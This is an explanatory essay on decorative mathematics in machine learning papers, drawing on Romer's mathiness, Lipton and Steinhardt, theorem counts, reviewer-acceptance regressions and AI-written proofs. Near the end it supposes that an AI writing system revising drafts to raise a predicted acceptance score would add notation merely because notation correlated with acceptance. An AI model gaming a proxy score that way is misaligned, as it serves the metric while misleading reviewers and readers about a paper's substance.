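# Decorative mathematics in machine learning papers and its effect on the field's beliefs

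## What decorative mathematics is

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of its research appears in method papers, in which researchers propose a new technique and try to show that it beats earlier ones. The technique might be a new training procedure, the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A method paper describes the problem and the method, gives some reason to expect it to work, and reports experiments comparing it with older methods on shared test data. Careful papers add an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see whether the result depends on it. Many papers also have a theory section with theorems and proofs.

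Decorative mathematics is formal content that a reader could delete without weakening the evidence for the paper's main claim. It may still be true, difficult and original. In *How to improve your mathematical writing*, a guide for authors, Rieck calls much the same thing "cosmetic mathematics" and advises leaving it out.

The field's rules don't require a method paper to contain a theorem. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine learning conferences, asks reviewers whether theoretical analysis or experimental results support a paper's claims, and either is enough. It has a separate category for theory papers, whose main contribution is analysis and proof, and tells reviewers not to penalise them for lacking experiments. The theorem is the main claim of a theory paper, so deleting it would remove the paper's main contribution. Decorative mathematics is mostly a problem in papers whose main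 claim is about how well something performs.

### Theorems, assumptions, proofs and bounds

A theorem is a statement that certain conditions, called its assumptions, guarantee a conclusion. Its proof is the chain of steps from the assumptions to the conclusion. A bound is a theorem whose conclusion puts a limit on some quantity.

The developers of a spam filter want to know its true error rate, the share of all future email it would misjudge, but they cannot measure it. They can set aside n emails as a test set and count the filter's mistakes there. By Hoeffding's inequality (1963), the measured and true rates differ by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²), where exp is the exponential function. With 10,000 emails and a margin of two percentage points (t = 0.02), this limit is 2·exp(−8), or about 0.0007. So if the filter misjudges 5% of the test set, its true error rate almost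 certainly lies between 3% and 7%. With only 100 emails, the same formula gives 1.85. Since no probability exceeds 1, that limit excludes nothing, and researchers call it a vacuous bound.

The inequality assumes that the test emails are independent draws from the same source as future email, and that the developers settled on the filter before looking at them. The proof starts with the exponential of λ times the number of mistakes in excess of its expected value, where λ is a positive number. Markov's inequality (the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level) limits the chance of an excess of at least t per email to exp(−λnt) times the average of that exponential. Because the emails are independent, the average splits into a product of n factors, one per email; without independence, the proof fails at this step. Each factor is at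 most exp(λ²/8), so choosing λ = 4t gives a bound of exp(−2nt²). The same argument covers a shortfall of mistakes, which accounts for the 2 in front.

The other assumption fails more often in practice. Suppose the developers try 3,000 filters on the same 10,000 emails and keep the best. The chance that the test set misleads them about at least one filter is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is about 2, so the bound is vacuous again. If they design later filters in response to earlier scores, even this bound no longer applies, because each new filter depends on the test emails. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the problem with a cartoon in which people test so many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne that one seems to have it. An assumption gap is a difference like this between what a theorem assumes and what people do when they run the method.

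Method papers also commonly include a convergence theorem, a proof that a training procedure approaches a solution under stated conditions. The usual condition is convexity. It means that if the model's error were the height of a landscape, with one position for every setting of the model's parameters, the landscape would be a single bowl, where every way down leads to the bottom. Neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, do not have bowl-shaped error landscapes.

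### From growth economics to machine learning

The best-known word for the looser uses of mathematics, "mathiness," comes from economics. Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, gave this name to a style that mixes words and symbols as mathematical theory does but "leaves ample room for slippage" between them. His definition also covers slippage between theoretical and empirical statements, though later users tend to leave this second part out.

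Romer contrasts a tight link between words and mathematics with a loose one. When Robert Solow wrote about capital, the word corresponded to a variable in the equations, to figures in national accounts and to machines anyone could look at. In a 2010 paper, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott introduced an input to production called "location". It had no unit of measurement, and they asserted without explanation that a country's supply of it was proportional to its population. Romer questioned this assumption by asking whether one more 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as one more five-year-old child.

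A subtler example concerns Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll. They derived steady long-run growth from an assumption about the spread of knowledge that was hard to justify, and offered a more plausible one as "observationally equivalent", in which knowledge starts out bounded and new knowledge arrives very rarely. The equivalence depends on the order of two limits. If time goes to infinity first and the arrival rate then goes to zero, growth comes out at the same positive rate. If the arrival rate goes to zero first, growth at any given date falls to zero. People observe an economy at particular dates, so the two cases would look quite different to them. Both calculations are correct, but the first doesn't justify the phrase "observationally equivalent".

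Growth theorists had split for some two decades over whether firms take market prices as given or have some power to set them, and Romer thought one camp was using mathiness to pass off academic politics as science. Romer feared that readers would eventually lose trust in mathematical theory. Readers who cannot easily tell mathiness from real theory first discount every mathematical article a little, and after enough disappointments they stop reading such articles seriously. Authors then have no reason to do the hard work. On a web page about the paper, Romer also worries that mathiness will provoke a backlash against the genuine theory it imitates.

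In December 2017, two machine learning researchers argued publicly over whether the field had too little theory. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, was accepting an award for lasting influence at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and used the talk to compare current machine learning to alchemy, because researchers relied on methods they did not understand. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day (Synced, 2017). *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* called the comparison insulting and, worse, wrong. LeCun argued that engineering has nearly always come before theory, because theorists gravitate to simple phenomena until a complicated one becomes useful. The telescope preceded optics, for example, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. LeCun added that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked,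 because they had no convergence guarantees and convex methods came with proofs.

LeCun, who gave that history, had spent those years on the losing side. Later work mostly supports his narrower point that a method can be excellent long before anyone can explain it. *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure*, an essay in The Gradient on the changing role of mathematics in the field, reports that carefully principled designs produced marginal gains over the past decade, while the large advances came from engineering and scale.

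In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical work matters and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help". Rahimi wanted simple experiments and simple theorems as small building blocks that a newcomer could learn from. Rahimi and LeCun disagreed about how alarmed to be, but neither gave a reason to add a theorem that has no bearing on the method.

Seven months later, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) brought Romer's word "mathiness" to machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They listed it as one of four bad habits and used it to mean mixing formal and informal claims, which lets vague definitions hide problems in the theory and apparent technical depth make weak prose more persuasive. They described three forms of it.

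The clearest form of decorative mathematics is the spurious theorem, which authors insert to lend authority to experimental results even though its conclusion does not support the paper's main claims. Jacob Steinhardt admitted to doing this in an earlier paper, which discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", a type of random process, at greater length than its learning algorithm needed. Another example is the optimiser Adam, a widely used training procedure whose convergence theorem covers only the convex case and whose proof later turned out to be wrong.

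Other claims are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. In a 2014 paper, Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that neural networks are hard to train because of saddle points (flat spots where the error landscape rises in some directions and falls in others) rather than local minima (valleys that are not the deepest). As partial evidence, they cited a physics paper on random landscapes and stated that in high dimensions all local minima probably have an error "very close" to the lowest one. This reads like a theorem but isn't backed by one, so a reader cannot tell whether the gap vanishes as the dimension grows or is just small in typical settings. Lipton and Steinhardt guessed that it was partly the latter. They also acknowledged that the paper's broader point was clearer and that Dauphin and colleagues had tested it.

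Labelling mathematical statements by how rigorous they are would solve much of this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, reserves the unqualified word "theorem" for statements with fully specified hypotheses and a proof, either in the text or in the literature. It labels summaries of research "informal" and formulas that only organise an idea "schematic".

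In the last form, authors invoke theory too broadly. A common example is the no free lunch theorem, roughly that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Researchers cite it to excuse methods that lack guarantees, but it does not rule out methods that have them.

Zachary Lipton encountered the pressure behind such habits early in his doctorate, when an experienced postdoctoral researcher read a draft and advised adding equations. The postdoc said, without defending the system, that more equations tend to convince reviewers that a paper has depth, even when the equations are hard to decipher. This single anecdote cannot show how common the pressure is.

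### Four cases to keep apart

Mathiness is a fault in the link between words and symbols, while decoration depends on the link between a theorem and the paper's main claim. The two overlap, but a perfectly precise theorem can be decorative. Reviewers' vocabulary does not help much here. *ActReview* (2026) sorts the weaknesses that reviewers find in papers, with separate labels for flawed theoretical assumptions and for a mismatch between theory and practice, but assumptions that fail in practice fit both. There are four cases to distinguish, and the spam filter can illustrate most of them.

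A theorem may support the paper's claim. If the claim is that the filter's true error rate is below 7%, and the developers tested one finished filter on 10,000 fresh emails, then Hoeffding's inequality is part of the evidence. Without it, the reader knows that the measured error rate was 5% but not how far the true rate might be from that. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008) is a published example. Its method passes the inputs through randomly chosen functions and computes a weighted sum of the results. Its theorem bounds the method's test error, which is what a user cares about, in terms of the amount of data and the number of random functions.

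An idealised theorem may still predict what happens even though everyone knows its assumptions are false. Researchers reuse popular test sets far more than the bounds permit, and by the arithmetic above the scores ought to be worthless, but replications suggest that the benchmarks still track real progress. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offered an explanation. They measured the similarity of proposed models, found that many make similar predictions, and proved that such similarity reduces the damage from reuse. If two filters err on nearly the same emails, a test set that misleads about one also misleads about the other, so the chances of error overlap instead of adding up. The replications had already given researchers reason to trust the benchmarks, and the theorem helped explain why they held up, using a condition that had been checked.

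A theorem can also be correct but irrelevant. Suppose the spam paper's main claim is that a new component is the reason for the filter's accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the measured error, but it has no bearing on whether the component is responsible, which an ablation would test. Reviewers sometimes object to this. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), which distils reviewers' expectations from conference outcomes, includes one from reviews of rejected papers that a paper should not advertise a theoretical framework as its contribution unless the derivation uses it. The checklist that NeurIPS requires authors to complete is a weaker filter. Its question on theory covers whether they have stated all assumptions and given complete proofs, so an irrelevant theorem can pass.

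Finally, a step in the proof may not follow. The theorem may still be true and provable another way. Romer found a faulty step in a paper by Lucas, where the proof needed a fraction to be less than 1 but a formula on the same page implied that it was greater. Romer wrote that such oversights are "distressingly easy" to make and are not a sign of mathiness. The damage depends on how much of the paper's claim rested on the theorem.

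Proof errors should become rarer, because AI systems now write proofs for formal verification, in which a computer checks every step using a proof assistant such as Lean. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, argues that as correct proofs come to take almost no effort, a paper's value must come from its choice of problem and from a line of reasoning that others can criticise and reuse. Machine checking does not show whether the mathematics is relevant. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) formalises five statistical arguments and confirms the conclusions of the sources it cites, though one condition had no basis in those sources. It leaves people to decide, among other things, whether a formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

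In these examples the same inequality supported one claim and was irrelevant to another. A theorem is decorative only in relation to a particular claim, so anyone who calls a theorem decorative has to name the claim. The word does not imply bad faith, since an author may add an irrelevant theorem because a reviewer asked for one or out of interest in the mathematics. Romer accused a faction of playing politics, but Lipton and Steinhardt dropped that accusation when they borrowed his term "mathiness". They wrote that showing one of the patterns they criticized does not make a paper bad or indict the people who wrote it. They drew their examples mainly from established researchers they admired, and from their own papers, to spare junior colleagues who could not easily respond.

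## How common it is and why authors add it

A script can count the theorems in a collection of papers, but someone has to read each paper and judge what its theorem contributes to the main claim to tell whether it is decorative. Theorem counts therefore give only an upper bound on the number of decorative theorems.

### Counting theorems

*Scienceography* (Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yan, 2012) counted theorems in papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers in several fields post their work. Authors usually upload the LaTeX code used to typeset their papers, so a script can search it for the commands that mark a theorem. In April 2011, the researchers collected all of the site's computer science papers, about 26,000, and about 39,000 mathematics papers. They found theorems in 48% of the computer science papers and at least 71% of the mathematics papers. Papers with theorems had a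 similar number in both fields, averaging 4.85 in computer science and 5.51 in mathematics.

These figures predate the boom in neural networks and cover all of computer science, including cryptography and the analysis of algorithms, where a theorem is often the main result. Still, AI papers of that time do not seem to have been unusual. When Cormode and colleagues trained a program to pick out papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category from features such as the number of theorems, it was right only 57.4% of the time.

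A more recent but very small count covers machine learning itself. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, Wielinga (2026) hand-labelled 20 papers from NeurIPS 2024. Five were purely empirical, two were purely theoretical and 13 were "hybrid", with both theoretical and experimental contributions. If those 20 were a random draw, the true share of hybrids could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

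Decorative mathematics is most likely to appear in hybrid papers. That leaves at most 13 candidates among the 20 papers in this sample, and possibly none of the 13 contains any.

### How one would measure assumption gaps

Neither count measures how often a theorem's assumptions hold for the method the paper proposes. That would require labelling by hand the theorems in a random sample of papers.

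ICLR, another large machine learning conference, is a good source of papers because it publishes its rejected submissions as well as the accepted ones. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026), a study of how well a program can predict acceptance from the paper alone, found 45,328 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2026 on the public reviewing site OpenReview. By comparing accepted and rejected papers, the raters could also learn whether reviewers filter out theorems that don't fit the method.

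The raters would need about 96 papers with theorems to estimate the share that have an assumption gap to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 385 to estimate it to within five. If the Delft proportion of 65% is roughly right, they would have to draw about 590 papers to find 385 hybrids. At nearly five theorems per paper, those hybrids would contain about 1,900 theorems, so the raters should decide in advance which ones to label, such as only the theorem that the abstract or introduction mentions first.

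Each assumption of the chosen theorem would then get one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holds by design | The way the authors built or ran the method guarantees it | Developers draw the test emails at random from the mail the filter will see |
| Checked | The authors measured it | Researchers measure how similar the models are before relying on their similarity |
| Unknown | The paper and its code give no way to tell | A theorem needs the noise in training to stay below a limit that nobody reports |
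| False | The method as run violates it | A theorem assumes a bowl-shaped error landscape and the method trains a neural network |

A theorem that rests on a false assumption can still predict what happens, so it is not necessarily decorative. The raters would therefore also judge whether the evidence for each paper's main claim would be weaker without the theorem. The share of papers with a decorative theorem could be quite different from the share with a false assumption.

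Two people should label every paper independently, without knowing its authors or whether the conference accepted it. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items the raters agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on if each assigned labels at random in their own original proportions. Suppose each rater calls 80 of 100 assumptions false and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

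Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly everything gets the same label, which could easily happen here. If one rater calls all 20 assumptions false and the other calls 19 of them false, they agree 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero. When Wielinga had five annotators fill in the NeurIPS checklist for an overlapping set of papers, some pairs of annotators scored 0.00 on questions to which almost every paper had the same answer. Wielinga therefore published the raw agreement as well, and a study of assumptions should do the same.

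A language model could do some of the labelling, but the Delft results suggest where it would make mistakes. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the human label on all 20 papers in the three-way classification, and it did well on checklist questions that papers answer in a dedicated section. It did much worse when the relevant facts were scattered through the paper, scoring as low as 47% on the licences of existing data and software, and it answered "no" when the facts were in supplementary files it did not have. Details of how the authors ran the method are often in such places. The human annotators were also more likely than the model to answer "no" on whether a paper gave complete assumptions and proofs. Stronger models with access to the code may avoid some of these errors, but people would still need to label part of the sample themselves to check the model's labels.

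### Whether mathematics impresses reviewers

Many authors think decorative mathematics helps a paper get accepted. Lipton heard this from a postdoc, and Weiherer and Egger (2023) parodied the belief in *From Zero to Hero*, which presents a system that rewrites a paper's equations until nobody can follow them, so that awestruck reviewers accept the paper. Its "popular tricks" include using as many Greek letters as possible and adding unnecessary sums, integrals and physical constants. The parody depends on researchers recognising the belief, but that is not evidence that the belief is true.

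Data from Konan and colleagues allow a rough test. They assembled about 25,000 ICLR submissions and nearly 84,000 arXiv papers, half of each set accepted and half rejected. Before training any large model, they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of acceptance from a weighted sum of simple features such as length. Each weight is the change in the log-odds of acceptance when one feature rises by one standard deviation, a typical spread between papers, and the others stay fixed. These are some of the weights.

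| Feature | ICLR | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Paper length | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| References to figures, per page | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| Mentions an ablation | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| Mathematical notation, per 1,000 words | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| Vocabulary of theory, such as "bound" and "complexity" | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Words such as "Theorem", "Lemma" and "Proof" | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| References to equations, per page | −0.01 | +0.01 |

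For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, the weight on notation raises that chance to about 55% in the arXiv data and to 51.5% at ICLR. A paper one standard deviation above average on all four mathematical features in the table would reach about 57% in the arXiv data and 54% at ICLR, while a paper one standard deviation longer than average would reach about 62% in both. Most features in the regression have weights between −0.05 and +0.10, so mathematical notation does not stand out at ICLR.

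The notation feature is also a poor proxy for theorems because it counts pairs of dollar signs, which surround each symbol or formula in the extracted text. Mentioning the learning rate η twenty times adds twenty to a paper's count, even if the paper contains no proofs. The words that announce theorems and proofs are closer to what a decorative section would add, and their weights are small in both sets.

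The larger weight comes from the arXiv data, but the ICLR figures are more reliable because ICLR publishes its decisions. For arXiv, Konan and colleagues had to infer rejections, counting a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but did not appear in that conference's proceedings. Some of those papers may never have been submitted to the conference.

Even a reliable association between mathematics and acceptance would not show what causes it. Reviewers may like mathematics, careful researchers may both write more of it and do better experiments, or fields that use more notation may have higher acceptance rates. Some of the mathematics could also be a result of review, since the ICLR files date from after authors replied to reviewers, and many of the accepted arXiv papers are versions uploaded after review. A paper that gained a derivation because a reviewer asked for it would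 count as an accepted paper with more mathematics.

The regression could, however, understate how much theorems help. Cormode and colleagues found that each theorem went with about 600 extra words, and length has the largest weight in the table. The regression holds length fixed when it estimates the weight on theorem words, so if theorems help partly by making a paper look more substantial, it attributes that part of the effect to length.

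A paper's appearance seems to carry some information about whether it will be accepted. Konan and colleagues trained models to predict ICLR decisions, and those that saw images of the pages reached 68.3% accuracy, against 66.0% for those that saw only the text. When the researchers shrank ten pages into a single picture, in which an untrained version of the model could read only about 30% of the words, accuracy fell by just 2.2 points. Dense equations affect how a page looks, but so do figures, tables and layout, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

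The evidence from natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, is thinner. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) compared short word sequences in accepted and rejected submissions to the field's 2018 ACL conference. They wrote that accepted papers "tend to use more mathematics (of a particular kind)", based on one sequence, "(z x)", which they picked by hand from those most typical of accepted papers. It probably comes from formulas such as p(z | x), the probability of a hidden variable z given an input x, which belong to one family of models. Their other picks included the names of researchers working on a popular topic and the name of a fashionable technique, so "(z x)" may also reflect a fashion.

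The same researchers read about 300 complaints from the ACL reviews. Leaving aside technical faults, 28% concerned evaluation and analysis, such as missing ablations, missing significance tests and weak baselines, and 18% concerned the writing. Novelty and data accounted for 8% each and motivation for 5%. Gao and colleagues do not list a shortage of theory among the common complaints. An author trying to please reviewers at that conference would have done better to run an ablation than to add theory.

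Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested experimentally whether mathematics causes better ratings, though outside machine learning. The 200 participants all had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. They judged the quality of two published studies, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, from the abstracts. Eriksson had added to one of the abstracts a sentence from an unrelated paper, containing an equation that made no sense there. The sentence announced a mathematical model that "is developed to describe sequential effects", according to *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013), an article on the political science site Good Authority.

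Participants tended to rate the abstract with the meaningless equation higher, but Eriksson did not find the effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. (Good Authority reports that the equation did impress medical graduates, which contradicts Eriksson's own abstract.) Eriksson used the same abstracts with and without the sentence containing the equation, so that sentence must be responsible for the difference. A regression on published papers could not establish this.

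Machine learning reviewers mostly resemble the participants who were not swayed by the equation. This is weak evidence that reviewers don't fall for nonsense, since it rests on a missing effect in one part of a 200-person sample. A decorative theorem also differs from a nonsense equation in that it is usually competent and relevant to the general topic, and a reviewer from a neighbouring speciality may be unable to tell in an evening whether it has any bearing on the experiments. People with technical training could be unimpressed by a stray equation in an abstract and still give credit for four pages of correct proofs.

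A direct test of whether decorative mathematics affects review scores would use real method papers with theorem sections that raters had already judged decorative. Half the reviewers would get the full paper, and half would get a version without the section or any mention of it in the introduction. The experiments would be identical and, by the definition of decorative mathematics, so would the evidence for the main claim. Any difference in average scores would therefore be the effect of the decoration. Ideally the organisers would run the test outside a real conference, so that no author's career depended on which version reviewers saw.

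Authors may add mathematics without being sure that it helps. Conference decisions are very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions in 2014 and 2021, each would have rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. Konan and colleagues, who recount these experiments, found that their own models did little better than chance on papers with middling review scores. An author with a paper in that range cannot know what will get it accepted, and may see a theorem as an easy precaution against the criticism that the work lacks depth. Seeing theorems in colleagues' papers makes this precaution look normal.

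### Equations and the people who use a paper

Reviewers are supposed to finish a paper, but other readers can stop at the first page of equations. Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson reported in 2012 that biology papers with more equations tended to receive fewer citations. This is also a correlation, and highly theoretical papers may have fewer potential readers. If equations do drive readers away, adding them can help an author with reviewers but reduce the paper's wider readership.

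A moderate amount of mathematics seems to help people who try to use a method. Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, spent eight years trying to reproduce the results of 255 papers by writing new code from the text, and succeeded with 162. Raff then studied what made some papers faster to reproduce than others (*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, 2021). Raff could calculate the time taken for 90 of the successes, using start dates from a reference manager and completion dates from a code archive.

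Survival analysis comes from medicine, where it estimates how long patients live given their age or treatment. Raff used it to estimate how long a paper takes to reproduce, so a shorter survival time is better. The method can also use the failures, by counting a paper Raff could not reproduce as one not yet reproduced after a certain time, just as a medical study counts patients who are still alive when it ends. Raff set that time at 218.8 days, the average for the successes, and got similar results with the median of 53.5 days.

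In a simple version of the model, where each extra equation has the same proportional effect, neither equations nor proofs made a detectable difference. A more flexible version, which let the effect vary, fitted the data better. In that version, papers with no equations took longer to reproduce, and papers with up to about five equations a page took less time. More proofs also went with faster reproduction, up to about one proof for every two pages, but the gain was smaller than from a moderate number of equations. Papers that balanced theory with experiment were quicker to reproduce than mostly empirical ones, and mostly theoretical papers were slower. Raff suggested putting a few well-chosen equations in the main text and the full proofs in an appendix.

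Equations that define the method should help because a formula for the update rule specifies exactly what to code, while prose leaves room for guessing. This argument is weaker for a theorem about convergence, which a programmer can usually skip. The association with proofs may come from authors who are careful in every part of the paper. Raff also warned that the results are initial evidence, because one person made all the attempts, at irregular intervals and alongside other work. Another reproducer with different training might find the same equations a hindrance.

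### When theorems become cheap

Until recently, writing a theorem took time and training. A reviewer who could not judge whether the theorem mattered could at least infer that its author had spent weeks thinking formally about the method. Even an irrelevant theorem was therefore somewhat useful as a signal about the person who wrote it.

AI systems have made it much cheaper to use mathematics as a signal. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes an open-source system in which 23 specialised AI agents turn a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, mainly in machine learning theory. An optional set of agents proposes formal claims, tries to prove them and checks the attempts. These agents add about $10 to $20 to the cost of a typical run, raising it from $10–$40 to $20–$60. A run that includes them takes between one and two and a half hours. A full campaign of several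 runs for one paper costs $100 to $400.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues built their system to resist loose mathematics, and they cite the literature on mathiness as a reason. They instruct its agents to align the mathematics with the experiments, and an internal reviewer agent caps a draft's score at 4 if formal claims lack a proof sketch or a record of verification. A decorative theorem can still pass that test. Abdelmoneum and colleagues state that the system cannot guarantee scientific correctness and that people remain responsible for its claims. They wrote in early 2026 that the output of such systems still fell short of serious academic standards. AI models have become much better at mathematics since then, and other authors are free to use systems without these safeguards.

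A theorem is weaker evidence that an author understands the method when theorems are easier to write. As a made-up example, suppose half of all authors understand their method well. When theorems are hard to write, 60% of those authors include one, as do 20% of the rest. A reader who sees a theorem should then raise the probability that the author understands the method from 50% to 75%, because 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A reader who sees no theorem should lower it to 33%. If theorems become so easy to write that 90% of the authors who understand their method include one, and so do 80% of the others, seeing a theorem raises the probability only to 53%. Seeing none still lowers it to 33%.

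With these numbers, a theorem does most of its former job of recommending an author poorly, but leaving it out looks as bad as before. The advantage of including one has shrunk from 42 percentage points to about 20, but producing one used to take weeks of work and now costs about as much as a meal. Authors therefore have more reason to add theorems than they used to, even though readers learn less from each one. The pressure would ease only if reviewers stopped holding a missing theorem against a paper, or if practically everyone included one and reviewers could learn nothing from its presence.

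The loss is greatest for decorative theorems, which were useful to reviewers mostly as signals about their authors. A theorem that supports the main claim keeps its value as long as it is correct. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, limits the spam filter's true error rate whether a professor or a $20 run wrote out the proof.

Automated judging could add to the pressure to include mathematics. Konan and colleagues present their acceptance predictor as a first step toward having AI evaluate research, including research that AI systems produce. If an AI writing system revises its drafts to raise a predicted acceptance score, it will tend to add whatever went with acceptance in past papers. If the predictor has picked up the association with mathematical notation, the system will tend to add notation, even if notation never influenced any reviewer and was only a habit of careful authors.

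## Identify which claim the theorem supports

A reader can check a theory section by writing down the paper's main claim and the theorem's conclusion in plain words, then asking whether the conclusion makes the claim more likely. If the theorem also covers methods that perform badly, it cannot explain why the paper's method performs well. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on the explanation to make a prediction or get a system to work.

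### The theorem is about something else

The "staged strong Doeblin chains" that Steinhardt regretted come from work on predicting things with many interdependent parts, such as words. Steinhardt and Liang (2015), in *Learning Fast-Mixing Models for Structured Prediction*, used Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program can sample from a complex model by running such a chain until its state barely depends on where it started. The number of steps this takes is the chain's mixing time, and in practice it is hard to tell whether a chain has mixed. Steinhardt and Liang therefore made the chain restart from a simple model with probability ε at each step, and otherwise take a step under the complex model. The states after a restart don't depend on those before it, so the chain mixes in about 1/ε steps.

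The paper's main claim is that training through such a chain works better than training with ordinary sampling. The 1/ε result is relevant to this claim because the learning algorithm needs samples from the mixed chain, and 1/ε bounds the computation per sample. In an experiment on recovering words from simulated finger movements across a keyboard, the method improved character accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over a standard sampler while using a fifth of the samples.

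The staged theorem extends the idea to chains with several stages, such as a restart followed by a simple model and then a complex one. It guarantees that these chains also mix quickly if they restart often enough. However, the paper's learning algorithm covers only the two-part chain. Steinhardt and Liang used staged chains in one experiment, without learning, to search for logical formulas that fit given examples. They measured how long the search took to find a correct formula, which is different from the mixing time because a chain can forget its starting point quickly and still rarely visit a correct formula. The evidence for staging is that this search was about 30% faster than plain random restarts, a result that does not depend on the theorem.

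The universal approximation theorem is a far more popular example. George Cybenko proved the best-known version in 1989. Take any continuous function f whose inputs are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer whose output is within ε of f(x) for every input x. The network has the form

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N σ(y_N·x + θ_N)

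where σ is a fixed S-shaped function and training would adjust the values of α, y and θ. Later versions allow almost any σ.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, write that people widely use this theorem to explain the success of neural networks. It is meant to support the claim that a network trained on examples will do well on new inputs, but it proves only that good parameter settings exist. As *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the theorem doesn't give the number of units N needed for a given accuracy, or a reason to expect training to find those settings. It also takes f as given, while a learner sees only a limited number of examples. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on an interval, but people don't take this as evidence that polynomials would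 make good image classifiers.

Popular accounts also tend to overstate the theorem. The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* introduces it by claiming that networks "can compute any function at all", though its next sentence allows for approximation. Cybenko's theorem covers only continuous functions. If f jumps from 0 to 1, any continuous network must be wrong by at least a half somewhere near the jump.

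A good network can exist even when no algorithm can reliably find it. Bastounis and colleagues proved that some near-optimal solutions to standard training problems are networks that no randomised algorithm can compute with probability above one half. They also proved that for some classification problems, accurate and stable networks exist, but any network whose size is fixed in advance is either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that tiny changes to the input can make its answer wrong. This second theorem covers only a particular, though infinite, family of problems, a restriction the paper's abstract leaves out. It shows that instability is sometimes unavoidable at a fixed size, but not that it is unavoidable for recognising photographs.

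*A note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem* (Wang, 2025) also describes a slip in Cybenko's proof. Cybenko assumed that step functions can approximate any bounded function, but no step function with finitely many steps stays within a half of a sine wave that continues forever. The proof can easily be repaired along the same lines, because the inputs lie in a bounded region, where step functions can approximate a sine wave as closely as needed. Wang doubted that such a repair would be easy. Whether or not the proof is correct, the theorem is not a result about training.

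### The prose goes beyond the mathematics

Sometimes the theorem is about roughly the right thing, but the paper's summary is stronger than what anyone proved. One example is the claim that local minima are nearly as good as the global minimum. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, based it on a calculation by two physicists.

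Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied random landscapes whose height varies smoothly. They calculated how many critical points, places where the ground is level, there are on average at each height and index. A critical point's index is the share of directions that lead down from it. In high dimensions, height and index are tightly linked. Critical points at middling heights are almost all saddle points, while those below a certain height are almost all minima.

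Bray and Dean's result supports Dauphin and colleagues' main argument that saddle points are the more common obstacle. To conclude that nearly all minima are close in height to the global one, Dauphin and colleagues would also need the height of the lowest point, which Bray and Dean did not calculate. A larger region has more chances to contain an exceptionally deep valley, but in Bray and Dean's formula the most common height of a minimum does not depend on the region's size. If heights at distant points are nearly independent, enlarging the region can therefore make the gap between a typical minimum and the global one as large as one likes, and adding dimensions does not remove it.

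A more recent result confirms that the size of the region matters. In *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, Azaïs and Delmas (2025) proved that random landscapes of this kind have three regimes, depending on how fast the region's volume grows with the number of dimensions. Critical points form layers by index in only one of them.

Dauphin and colleagues tested the physicists' predictions by training small neural networks on shrunken images. They found that critical points with higher error had more downward directions, as in the random landscapes. This is direct evidence for their claim about saddle points, at least in small networks.

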